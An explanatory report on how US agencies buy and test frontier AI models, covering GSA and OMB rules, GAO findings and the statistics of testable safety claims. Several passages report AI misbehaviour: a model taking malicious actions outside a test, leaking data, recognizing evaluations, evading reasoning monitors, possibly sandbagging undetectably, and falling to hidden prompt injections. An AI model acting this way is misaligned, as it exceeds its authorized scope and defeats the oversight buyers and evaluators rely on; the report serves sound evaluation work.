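The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys common goods and services for other agencies, launched a program called OneGov in April 2025 to negotiate prices for the whole government. That August it reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic each asked for $1 for the first year, and Google asked for 47 cents per agency. OneGov has kept growing. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported that a Maryland firm would offer discounts on software licenses and pilots until September 2028.

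GSA pays for some testing itself. It runs a platform called USAi that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots, and its officials told GAO that they were running a set of reliability tests on models before awarding multi-year contracts. Such tests can show that a model is generally capable, but an agency that wants to use the model to assess benefit claims still has to pay to find out how well it handles them.

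Suppose an agency with 1,000 employees would normally pay $300 per employee for a yearly AI subscription, or $300,000 in total. Testing the model on the agency's own work takes another $100,000 of staff time, which adds a third to the bill. If the subscription costs $1, testing is almost the whole bill. A manager may struggle to justify spending $100,000 to check a nearly free product, even though a wrong decision on a claim does the same harm at either price.

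The agency also loses its financial leverage. It could withhold 20 percent until the model passed the tests, which would be $60,000 at the normal price but only 20 cents at a price of $1. The supplier is mainly interested in what the agency will pay after the first year, and by then many employees may depend on the chatbot. If the agency discovers a serious fault only then, it can't act on it without disrupting their work.

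But low prices also make it cheap to compare models. Subscribing to three models for a year would cost $900,000 at the normal price and about $3 under such offers. An agency with $300,000, enough for one subscription at the normal price and no testing, could instead subscribe to all three and spend about $100,000 testing each on the agency's work. The offers can therefore lead to better testing if the agency keeps the money it saves and spends it on tests.

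### Buying through a reseller or an existing contract

Agencies can also buy a model from a cloud company or another reseller, which may know little about how the developer tested it. According to a DOD purchasing memo described in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), buyers can generally get more information from sellers closer to the original developer.

A reseller that earns a margin on each license or on usage has no direct reason to pay for more testing. GSA's new contract clause for language models gives it some responsibility. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the main contractor must use its best efforts to vet subcontractors that handle government data. It must also show that it has complied, partly by collecting signed statements from the subcontractors that they meet the requirements. These statements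 create a record, but a reseller can collect them without doing any testing.

Buying through an existing contract saves time because someone has already negotiated the terms, but those terms may not suit AI. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a generative AI tool to help communities write plans for reducing damage from disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so officials used an existing one. They told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the contract did not let them require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

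### Models on classified networks

In 2026 DOD also made agreements to run frontier models on classified networks, where staff handle secret intelligence and military plans. Few outside evaluators can work on such networks, so the government and suppliers' employees with security clearances do most of the testing there. A supplier may never see the requests its model handled badly, because they are secret.

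The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), usually called M-25-22, sets the main federal rules on buying AI but excludes AI bought as part of a national security system. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and management, issued it in April 2025. The White House set separate rules for national security in June 2026, so any agreement signed earlier that year came before them.

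Installing a model on a classified network costs the supplier money before many people can use it. Once it is installed, both the supplier and the government have reason to keep it, and a bad test result becomes harder to act on. But where new versions arrive slowly, testers have more time with each one.

### What GAO found in 13 purchases

GAO's April 2026 report is the most detailed public audit of how federal agencies buy AI. The auditors studied 13 acquisitions in depth: four each at DOD and the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. They analyzed 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. They also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department, whose National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops ways to test AI.

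GAO chose the 13 contracts for variety, so they do not show how common any problem is across the government. Only four of them used generative AI. The contracts also predate the Pentagon's awards and the $1 offers, which GAO examined less closely. The audit is therefore better evidence of how agencies bought AI in general than of how they buy the newest models.

GAO sorted the difficulties that officials described into six areas.

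| Challenge area | Example |
|---|---|
| Access to experts | VA staff lacked the technical expertise to set good criteria for choosing a supplier to help process benefit claims |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | FEMA could not share a model's damage assessments with state partners because it had not obtained the rights |
| Slow purchasing | VA leaders said that a standard contract could take two years to award |
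| Requirements and contract terms | DOD's Maven program could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries |
| Early testing and continuous evaluation | NIST officials said that well-defined, universal tests for AI did not yet exist |
| Price and total cost | The Army received an offer to license targeting software for about $300,000 per vehicle per year, and rejected it |

Officials at all five agencies reported problems in every area, partly because GAO had selected the problems that most of the agencies raised and then checked that the rest had them too.

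Most problems with requirements arose because agencies had not written any. Maven uses AI to identify possible military targets in imagery for people to assess. DOD first funded it without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly, and officials later found that they could not hold suppliers accountable. They have been adding performance measures to follow-on contracts. At GSA, the supplier of a building maintenance program added a customer service chatbot that the agency had not asked for, so GSA had no requirement to test it against.

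Users get new functions faster when suppliers introduce AI this way. But GAO warned that agencies whose contracts have no terms for AI face a greater risk of unexpected costs and of model drift, a gradual loss of reliability.

Early testing worked best where agencies made it part of choosing a supplier. After its early trouble, Maven gave several companies fairly small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. VA tried a tool for finding signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses, but retired it in January 2023, before it entered regular use, because officials had decided that it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. The testing was a success, but VA did not record what it had learned, even though it had several other AI projects for preventing suicide.

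Continuous evaluation matters because a model that passes its first test can do worse later if its data or its users' needs change. FEMA used a model to assess storm and flood damage from aerial photographs. Officials found that it had trouble telling types of homes apart, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record of these faults, and FEMA renewed the arrangement for another 12 months. A FEMA team in another state could have used the model without knowing where it was weak. The department told GAO in February 2026 that FEMA no longer used it.

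GSA officials said they also needed the results of their repeated tests for USAi to decide whether new versions of models were worth their often much higher prices. This gives a buyer a reason to keep testing even when nobody has reported a safety problem, but a test designed to compare value may miss rare and dangerous errors.

GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to record and share lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract terms. The agencies agreed. The recommendation would help the next buyer avoid FEMA's mistake but would not give that buyer the people or money to run tests.

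### The rules for most agencies

M-25-22 addresses many of the problems GAO described. It applies to solicitations that agencies issued from September 30, 2025, and to existing contracts that they renew under an option after that date. Agencies had until late December to update their policies. The Pentagon's four awards and the first $1 offers came before September 30.

When agencies compare proposals, they must test the products "to the greatest extent practicable". Contracts must let agencies monitor the system regularly, for example every three or six months. In their own evaluations, agencies must use data that resemble their real work and that the supplier cannot see. Otherwise, the supplier could prepare its model for the test questions, and a high score would be weak evidence of how well the model answers other questions.

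The supplier must provide the access and time that an independent evaluation needs. The agency may let the supplier do the testing instead, but it must watch the testing closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or repeat, where practicable. The contract must describe the supplier's own testing procedures and cannot stop officials from sharing them within the agency.

These are good terms, and an agency that enforced all of them would know much more about its AI than FEMA did about its planning tool. But the word "practicable" lets an agency with few experts test very little. Since the supplier has to provide only access and time, the agency must find its own testers or pay for them. OMB encourages agencies to tie contract incentives to performance but warns them to check that the measures reflect what they need. The warning matters because, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's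 model, a supplier puts its effort into whatever earns the bonus.

The rules are stricter for what OMB calls high-impact AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or safety. Agencies must try to identify such uses before they buy. Common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, are exempt if they have substantial other uses. But an employee can still paste a difficult benefits case into one.

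### The national security memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It covers DOD, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role, and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

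The policy has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the assurance pillar, agencies must make sure AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some the system was not designed for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's behavior toward given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct it. The assurance pillar also requires testing and restricts suppliers' power to change or disable a model. A later section covers these restrictions.

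Testers could turn these definitions into checks only after someone decides what "required" performance is and which conditions count. The memorandum required DOD (through the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence to do that work and submit standard methods for testing AI to two White House officials within 120 days. DOD and the intelligence agencies had the same 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers.

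Both deadlines fell on October 3, 2026, and it is unclear whether the agencies met either one. The test methods would go through a White House review before publication, and the agencies would publish them only "where appropriate", so the lack of a public document would not prove they missed the deadline.

The timetable required officials to design the faster purchasing process before they had final test methods to build into it, because the process was due on the same day as the draft methods. If the methods come late, the agencies can still buy quickly. It would have been safer to let each agency use the faster process only after it had adopted the test methods, because officials who wanted new models would then have had a reason to finish the methods.

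The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements. In principle, a company could lose its contract for repeatedly supplying unreliable systems, which would be a serious penalty. But officials under orders to adopt models "without delay" may be slow to end contracts over unreliability.

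### GSA's clause for language models

GSA's clause took effect on October 19, 2026, after two rounds of public comment. GSA planned to add it on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog of pre-negotiated contracts that many agencies buy from. The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. These include document and productivity tools, some of which M-25-22 exempts. The clause overrides a supplier's standard terms of service where the two conflict.

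The main purpose of GSA's AI acquisition policy is to protect government data, but it also covers testing. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. This gives officials more freedom than the June draft, which let them suspend use until the supplier fixed performance problems.

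An agency can use these powers without proving that the supplier broke the contract, which avoids the dispute over blame that can follow a failed weapon test. Suspending a chatbot is also much easier than refusing a finished aircraft, especially if a rival's model is available on the same platform.

The clause gives agencies a right to test but does not require them to, so an agency can sign it, run no assessments and still comply. "Safety" is one item in a list, without a definition or a minimum score, so two agencies could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A supplier that earns $1 from an agency loses almost no immediate revenue if the agency suspends it, though it may lose the renewal.

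GSA's June draft allowed it to run assessments without warning and without disclosing its benchmarks beforehand, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Keeping the test questions secret prevents a supplier from preparing its model for them, but keeping the standards secret is harder to defend because a supplier cannot aim for a level of safety it doesn't know. An agency can avoid most of this conflict by publishing what it will measure and the score a model needs, while keeping the questions private.

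The most prominent dispute over the drafts was about politics. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the early drafts repeated much of its wording. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA had removed most of this language. Suppliers must now make reasonable efforts to ensure that their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also provide documents and testing methods related to the principles if asked.

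Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, welcomed the change and said the original requirement had been unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought testing for bias was sensible but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Without a definition of the term, a supplier cannot show that its model passes a test for it.

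DOD went further the next day, October 20, when its purchasing office issued a memo with three templates for checking that models follow the principles. One helps officials choose what information to ask for, another lists the documents for bidders to submit, and the third has language for the final contract. The templates concern truthfulness and political neutrality, and DOD could use the same format to ask for evidence of safety.

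### European and British approaches

The European Commission has published voluntary model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, most recently in March 2025. The full version covers AI that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as some systems for deciding who gets public benefits, and a lighter version covers other AI. The full version requires the supplier to run a risk management system and keep technical documents and logs. The supplier must also test the product before delivery against measures and thresholds set in advance, whereas GSA's clause sets no threshold for passing.

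British guidance is mostly advice to buyers. It encourages them to bring together staff with different skills, examine their data before they go to market, describe the problem they want to solve instead of a particular product, and plan to test the system throughout its life. An experienced team can turn this advice into a good contract, but a small council without AI experts would probably get more use from the European clauses, which it can copy. Either way, the supplier must accept the terms, and a developer with millions of other customers may refuse.

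### Which pressures carry over from weapons

Buyers of frontier AI still have more reason to deliver it than to test it. DOD wants to close the gap between the AI its staff can use and what the public can use. Managers can easily count the employees who have access to a chatbot, but not the harm that testing prevents. DOD also repeated the pattern of concurrency by planning to assess the models' risks while it was already experimenting with them.

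Requirements creep is harder to see with AI. When the Air Force wanted the F-22 to attack ground targets, someone had to change the program. But an employee who has used a chatbot to draft letters can start using it to judge claims without anyone changing the contract, and nothing prompts the agency to test the new use.

Some of the worst pressures in the weapon programs are weaker or absent when an agency subscribes to a finished AI model. The agency does not pay for the model's development, so the supplier has no overrun on that contract to cover by cutting tests, and no progress payments to protect by hiding bad news, as the A-12's makers did. Faults discovered late are also easier to deal with. The agency can stop using the model the same day, and one repair by the developer can reach every user, whereas a fault in a new aircraft may require work on every one already built.

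Agencies that have built their own tools around a model lose part of this advantage. If 50 office programs depend on one company's model, replacing it means repeating the tests on all 50. M-25-22 tells agencies to guard against such dependence, mainly to keep prices down, but an agency that can switch suppliers can also make a more believable threat to suspend one.

Other pressures have little precedent in the weapon audits. A supplier can change the model after the agency has tested it. When the price is near zero, the agency has little payment to withhold. The developer finishes most of its testing before the agency gets involved, so the agency has to judge evidence it did not ask for. GSA's clause lists ideological content alongside safety, so an agency with two or three people who can test a model may have them work on whichever its leaders ask about first.

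## Writing a safety claim so that it can be tested

GSA's clause lets agencies test a language model for "safety" but does not define the word. A supplier can therefore claim that its model is safe, and no test result would clearly disprove the claim. A testable claim describes a particular failure and sets a limit on how often it may happen.

An agency might want an AI agent to answer people's questions about their benefit claims, look up records, explain decisions and ask for missing documents. It might expect 500,000 conversations a year and worry most that the agent will give one person's details to somebody else. Department of Veterans Affairs officials had a similar worry about AI for assessing benefit claims. They told GAO that the department's standard security terms did not protect veterans' information well enough, so they were writing fuller ones. They also said that government-wide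 standard language would help.

### The parts of the claim

A contract can turn "the agent is safe" into a requirement by filling in seven parts.

| Part | Wording for the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 3.1 of the agent, including its model, instructions, filters and access to the claims database |
| Use and conditions | Answering written questions from claimants and their relatives, in the agency's usual mix |
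| Harm | Giving any detail of a claimant's record to someone with no right to see it |
| Measure | The share of test conversations with a disclosure, according to a scoring program the agency has checked |
| Threshold | No more than 1 in 10,000 conversations |
| Confidence level | 95 percent |
| Consequence of failing | The agency refuses the delivery, and the supplier pays for repairs and a new test |

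If part of a safety claim is missing, the two sides can argue about it later. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. But DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether the "AI model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also had not said what behavior would invalidate the argument.

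The system includes its instructions, because changing their wording can change what the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

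The definition of the harm also affects the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counted failures in three ways. The narrowest count included only harmful answers, while the broadest added gibberish and failures to refuse. The benefits agency would have to decide, for instance, whether confirming that a named person has a claim counts as a disclosure. The agency also needs a second requirement, such as answering 95 percent of legitimate questions, because an AI agent that refused to discuss any record would never disclose one.

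The agency can work out the threshold from the number of conversations it expects and the number of failures it can tolerate. At about 500,000 conversations a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows an expected 50 or so disclosures. If the agency can tolerate only five, it needs a limit of 1 in 100,000. Officials should set the threshold before they see any results, which the Army failed to do when it surveyed soldiers about its IVAS headset.

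### How many trials the claim needs

An agent can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If it discloses a record in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no disclosures in n test conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which this would happen only 5 percent of the time, testers solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

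After n trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is often called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing it. Researchers in emergency medicine have recommended it for events that are rare or have not yet happened, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

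For the benefits agent, 3/n can be no more than 1/10,000, so the agency needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If the contract lets the agent pass with one or two failures, the test must include more conversations.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
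| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives similar figures for a simulated robot. Showing with 90 percent confidence that its failure rate was below 5 percent took 45 trials if none failed, 77 if one failed and 105 if two failed.

At a 95 percent confidence level, an agent whose true failure rate is at or above the limit will pass the test no more than 5 percent of the time. People often misread this to mean that an agent that passes has a 95 percent chance of being safe, but that chance also depends on how good such agents usually are.

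A short test can also fail a good product. An agent that discloses a record in 1 of 20,000 conversations, half the permitted rate, has a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 conversations without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74 percent. If the test instead runs for 63,000 conversations and allows up to two failures, these chances rise to 39 and 97 percent. A supplier that trusts its product might therefore offer to pay for a longer test.

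The contract should fix the number of trials in advance and restrict retakes. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test, but about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once if the supplier can take the test ten times. The agency could allow a retake only after a repair, and with new questions.

A contract with several claims needs more evidence for each. Testing for five harms at 95 percent confidence each carries up to a 25 percent chance of wrongly clearing the agent of at least one. One way to keep the overall confidence at 95 percent is to test for each harm at 99 percent. Each would then need about 46,000 clean trials, although one conversation can count as a trial for all five. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes a rule for automating a task safely, which requires the upper bound for every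 kind of error to fall below the rate that the owner of the work has chosen.

Judging 30,000 conversations by hand at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, so the agency will probably want a program to do the scoring. If the program catches only 80 percent of disclosures, the agency needs 37,500 conversations with no detected disclosures to support the same claim. It can measure this detection rate by planting known disclosures among the conversations.

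### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes independent trials, but test questions often resemble one another. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* collected 9,000 answers from each model to only 90 prompts. These answers are good evidence of how consistently a model handles those prompts, but much weaker evidence of how it handles other prompts.

Suppose the agency's 30,000 conversations consist of 300 questions with 100 variations of each. If all the variations of a question succeed or fail together, the agency has the equivalent of only 300 independent trials, and seeing no failures supports a limit of only 1 in 100 on the failure rate. If the outcomes are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the total number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per question and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. A correlation of only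 0.1 reduces the 30,000 conversations to the equivalent of about 2,750 independent trials, enough for a limit of roughly 1 in 900.

The calculation also fails for attackers, because they keep trying until something works and can then tell others. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, hid malicious instructions in material that GPT-6 Astra read while it worked. OpenAI reported an estimated 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0 percent for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benefits agency therefore needs a separate claim about attackers, with a limit set for a given number of attempts or hours of skilled effort.

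Skilled attackers can also provide evidence with few tests. In one of Kaur's examples, which uses invented percentages, an attack would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. An ordinary benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a harm happens once in 2,000 prompts instead of once in 1,000. But if an attack works equally well on safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence either way. An agency would have to estimate the real percentages, perhaps by having the testers attack a version with known weaknesses.

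Changes in how people use the system can make an accurate result out of date. For example, the agent might disclose records only when people ask on behalf of relatives, and do so in 1 of 250 such conversations. If these conversations make up 2 percent of the total, the overall rate is 1 in 12,500, which is within the limit. If a new rule leads more families to call and raises that share to 20 percent, the rate becomes 1 in 1,250, even though the agent hasn't changed.

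A mismatch can also make a system look worse than it is. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office work, Astra leaked data in 4.5 percent of cases even with its usual rules about asking for confirmation. That is 450 times the benefits agency's limit. But OpenAI had deliberately filled the tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Astra would leak data when answering routine questions.

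Testers may also miss whole types of failure. A common way to estimate the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new type is to divide the number of types seen exactly once by the number of conversations tested. If six types have each appeared once in 3,000 conversations, the estimate is 0.2 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that remains valid no matter when the testers decide to stop. The bound requires the test conversations to be drawn from the same population as later ones, so it does not cover conversations with a new kind of user.

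### Why benchmark scores can mislead a buyer

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. If the questions or similar material end up in a model's training data, the model may score well without being able to handle new questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that exposure to older flaws might have affected such results, so it also built a version of the test dated June to August 2026.

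Suppliers also choose which results to advertise. OpenAI said in its announcement of Astra that the model went beyond its authorized target in 0 percent of cases in a new test, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covered two planted services in unusually hard hacking tasks. OpenAI wrote in the system card, whose caveats it expanded six days after the launch, that this result did not show that Astra would respect every limit in real settings. The result is useful evidence of improvement on a known problem, but a buyer who read only the announcement could mistake it for a general finding.

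A supplier can also raise a score by rerunning a test under different conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts wondered whether this explained changes to Astra's published results, but did not establish that it did. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the system card did not give the number of items in OpenAI's internal test for false statements. Without that number, a buyer cannot calculate an upper bound.

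A harder problem is that models can recognize a test and may behave better during it. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend.

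OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. According to the highlights quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A model that recognizes a test is not necessarily hiding bad behavior. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor flagged about half as many serious problems for Astra as for Sol. The gap was slightly larger when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested. This suggests that recognizing tests did not cause the improvement, although a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

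### Tests that the buyer controls

The best protection against leaked questions is a test set the supplier has never seen, and OMB's purchasing rules already tell agencies to use one for their own evaluations. The benefits agency could build the set from past questions, replacing real claimants with invented people. A program could then easily detect whether a detail about an invented person appeared in a reply to somebody else, and no real person's privacy would be at risk.

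It is hard for an agency to keep its test questions secret when the model runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier receives every question. The contract can forbid the supplier from keeping the questions or training on them, but the agency may be unable to check. It is safer to use each set of questions only once.

Testing in the buyer's own setting is the best way to deal with unrealistic questions. The agent should have the same instructions, filters and database permissions it will have in use, since a result for the model alone may not apply to the whole system. Realistic tasks may also be harder to recognize as tests. In OpenAI's replay of past work, Astra showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6 percent of tasks. This was far less often than in Apollo's artificial scenarios, though the two groups measured recognition differently. The rate in the original work was 0.76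 percent, so the replay was not completely convincing as real use.

Agencies can go further by running the agent on real questions while staff check each reply before sending it. Because the questions are real, the model has no artificial scenario to detect. An agency with 500,000 conversations a year would collect 30,000 in about three weeks. Staff may overlook disclosures after hours of reading good replies, so a second person should check a sample. The agency would also need strict rules about what the supplier may see.

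Buyers can also ask evaluators to measure how well a model recognizes that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It looked for sabotage of safety research and examined how well the models could tell evaluation from real use. If a model is good at telling them apart, a buyer has reason to give less weight to its good behavior in such tests.

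### Safety cases for harms too rare to sample

Some failures would be unacceptable even if they were extremely rare. For example, the agency might set a limit of 1 in 10 million conversations, or once in 20 years, on the benefits agent sending thousands of records to a stranger. Testing that limit directly would take 30 million conversations without such a failure, which is 60 years of the agency's work.

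A safety case can support such a claim by combining several kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, an early formal use. For the benefits agent, the argument might rest on a database that releases no more than three records in any conversation. Engineers can inspect and test that limit because it is ordinary software. They would also have to show that the agent cannot change the limit or get around it by opening many conversations. If they succeed, the safety of thousands of records depends very little on how the model behaves.

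Safety cases can also reduce the number of trials needed to test less extreme limits. Directly testing a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean conversations. The agency could instead use 3,000 trials to show that the agent attempts a disclosure in no more than 1 in 1,000 conversations, then test a separate filter on 300 disclosures. If the filter catches them all, it misses no more than about 1 in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100,000, with at least 90 percent confidence.

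The multiplication works only if the filter catches the agent's real disclosures as reliably as the ones in its test. An attacker might ask the agent to write a record in code, which could get past both the agent and a filter that looks for names. If the filter missed half of the agent's real disclosures, the combined rate would be 1 in 2,000. A reviewer should therefore look for anything that could defeat both protections at once.

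Safety cases can fail because of a mistaken premise. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a dangerous model would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. They found that DeepMind's support for the premise was closer to an intuitive analogy than evidence. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, which made it possible to find the weakness.

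Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for frontier AI cover only the decision to release a finished model. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI developers mostly argue that they looked for dangerous behavior and did not find it. The criticism is fair, but AI developers would find it harder to argue from design decisions, because nobody knows which training decisions reliably produce safe behavior. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

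Buyers often lack the material for a full safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) discusses a fictional robot maker that wants to use an AI coding agent. It concludes that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own safety cases, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one. DeepMind has published a safety case, but it concerned use inside the company. An agency may therefore have to assume that the model can misbehave and rely on restrictions that the agency imposes.

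Reviewing a safety case also takes time. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's each spent about one day a week on it for three months, which is roughly four months' work for one person. Barrett and colleagues worry that officials under pressure to decide quickly will accept documents they do not understand, especially as AI can now write convincing ones. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason from it, predict what would follow, challenge it and revise it. They had designed tests of these abilities but had not yet tried them on anyone. Even an informal test, in which the official explains to a skeptical colleague how the agent might still leak records, could reveal that the official approved the safety case on trust alone.

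### Properties that cannot yet be tested to a contract's standard

Kaur's calculations show that clean test results provide only limited evidence about rare harms. If one model causes a certain harm at a rate below about 1 in 70,000 and another causes it half as often, even 100,000 clean trials would not double the odds that the tested model is the safer of the two. Kaur does not dismiss benchmarks, since 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 or higher with 95 percent confidence. For the rarest harms, buyers should ask for other kinds of evidence instead of a larger benchmark.

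More trials may not help at all if a model deliberately underperforms. For example, a model that can carry out a cyberattack might conceal that ability and score low when its developer tests for it. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, quoted OpenAI as admitting that if GPT-6 Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI did not say that Astra was doing so. A contract clause that forbids a model to hide its abilities would be nearly impossible to enforce if even the model's developer could not detect a violation.

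Broad promises that a model shares its users' goals or will never try to deceive them are hard to test. Testers can measure how often a model lies in particular situations, and a contract can set limits on those rates. But there is not yet an accepted way to estimate from these results how often the model would fail across all the situations it might encounter. The methods may improve, so a buyer could ask for the latest test results without making payment depend on them.

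For the benefits agent, the contract can instead require the software around the model to cap the number of records in a conversation, keep the filter outside the agent's control, and require a person's approval before anyone changes the cap or the filter. Testers can check all three without determining why the model behaves as it does.

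## What the buyer must be able to inspect

In 1995 Britain's Ministry of Defence ordered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters from Boeing for £259 million, according to Christian Today's *MoD blamed for Chinook 'cock-up'*. The helicopters Boeing delivered in 2001 met the contract's specification, but the ministry had bought them without access to the source code. The ministry therefore could not show that the cockpit software met British airworthiness standards, the Public Accounts Committee of the UK Parliament (2009) found. Crews could fly the helicopters only in clear weather and above 500 feet, according to Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004), and the ministry put them in storage.

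The ministry lacked evidence that the software was safe, though nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The contract did not require anyone to analyze the software against British defense standards. Army Technology, citing The Times, reported that Boeing refused to hand over the code when officials later asked for it.

In 2004 auditors expected the ministry to spend another £127 million to bring the helicopters into service by 2007. That project moved slowly, and in March 2007 the ministry canceled it because it needed more helicopters in Afghanistan. That December it signed a contract to convert the original helicopters to the older Mk2 standard, which was less capable but would be ready two years sooner. The National Audit Office reported in 2008 that the total cost would be about £422 million, 63 percent more than the original price. It also criticized the ministry's slow decisions, so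 the missing evidence does not explain all of the extra £163 million.

Meanwhile, crews in Afghanistan flew older Chinooks with added equipment for night missions. The committee reported that this equipment made the helicopters harder to fly and was a key risk to their airworthiness. The lack of evidence about the eight stored helicopters had contributed to the risk these crews faced.

### Why late access costs more

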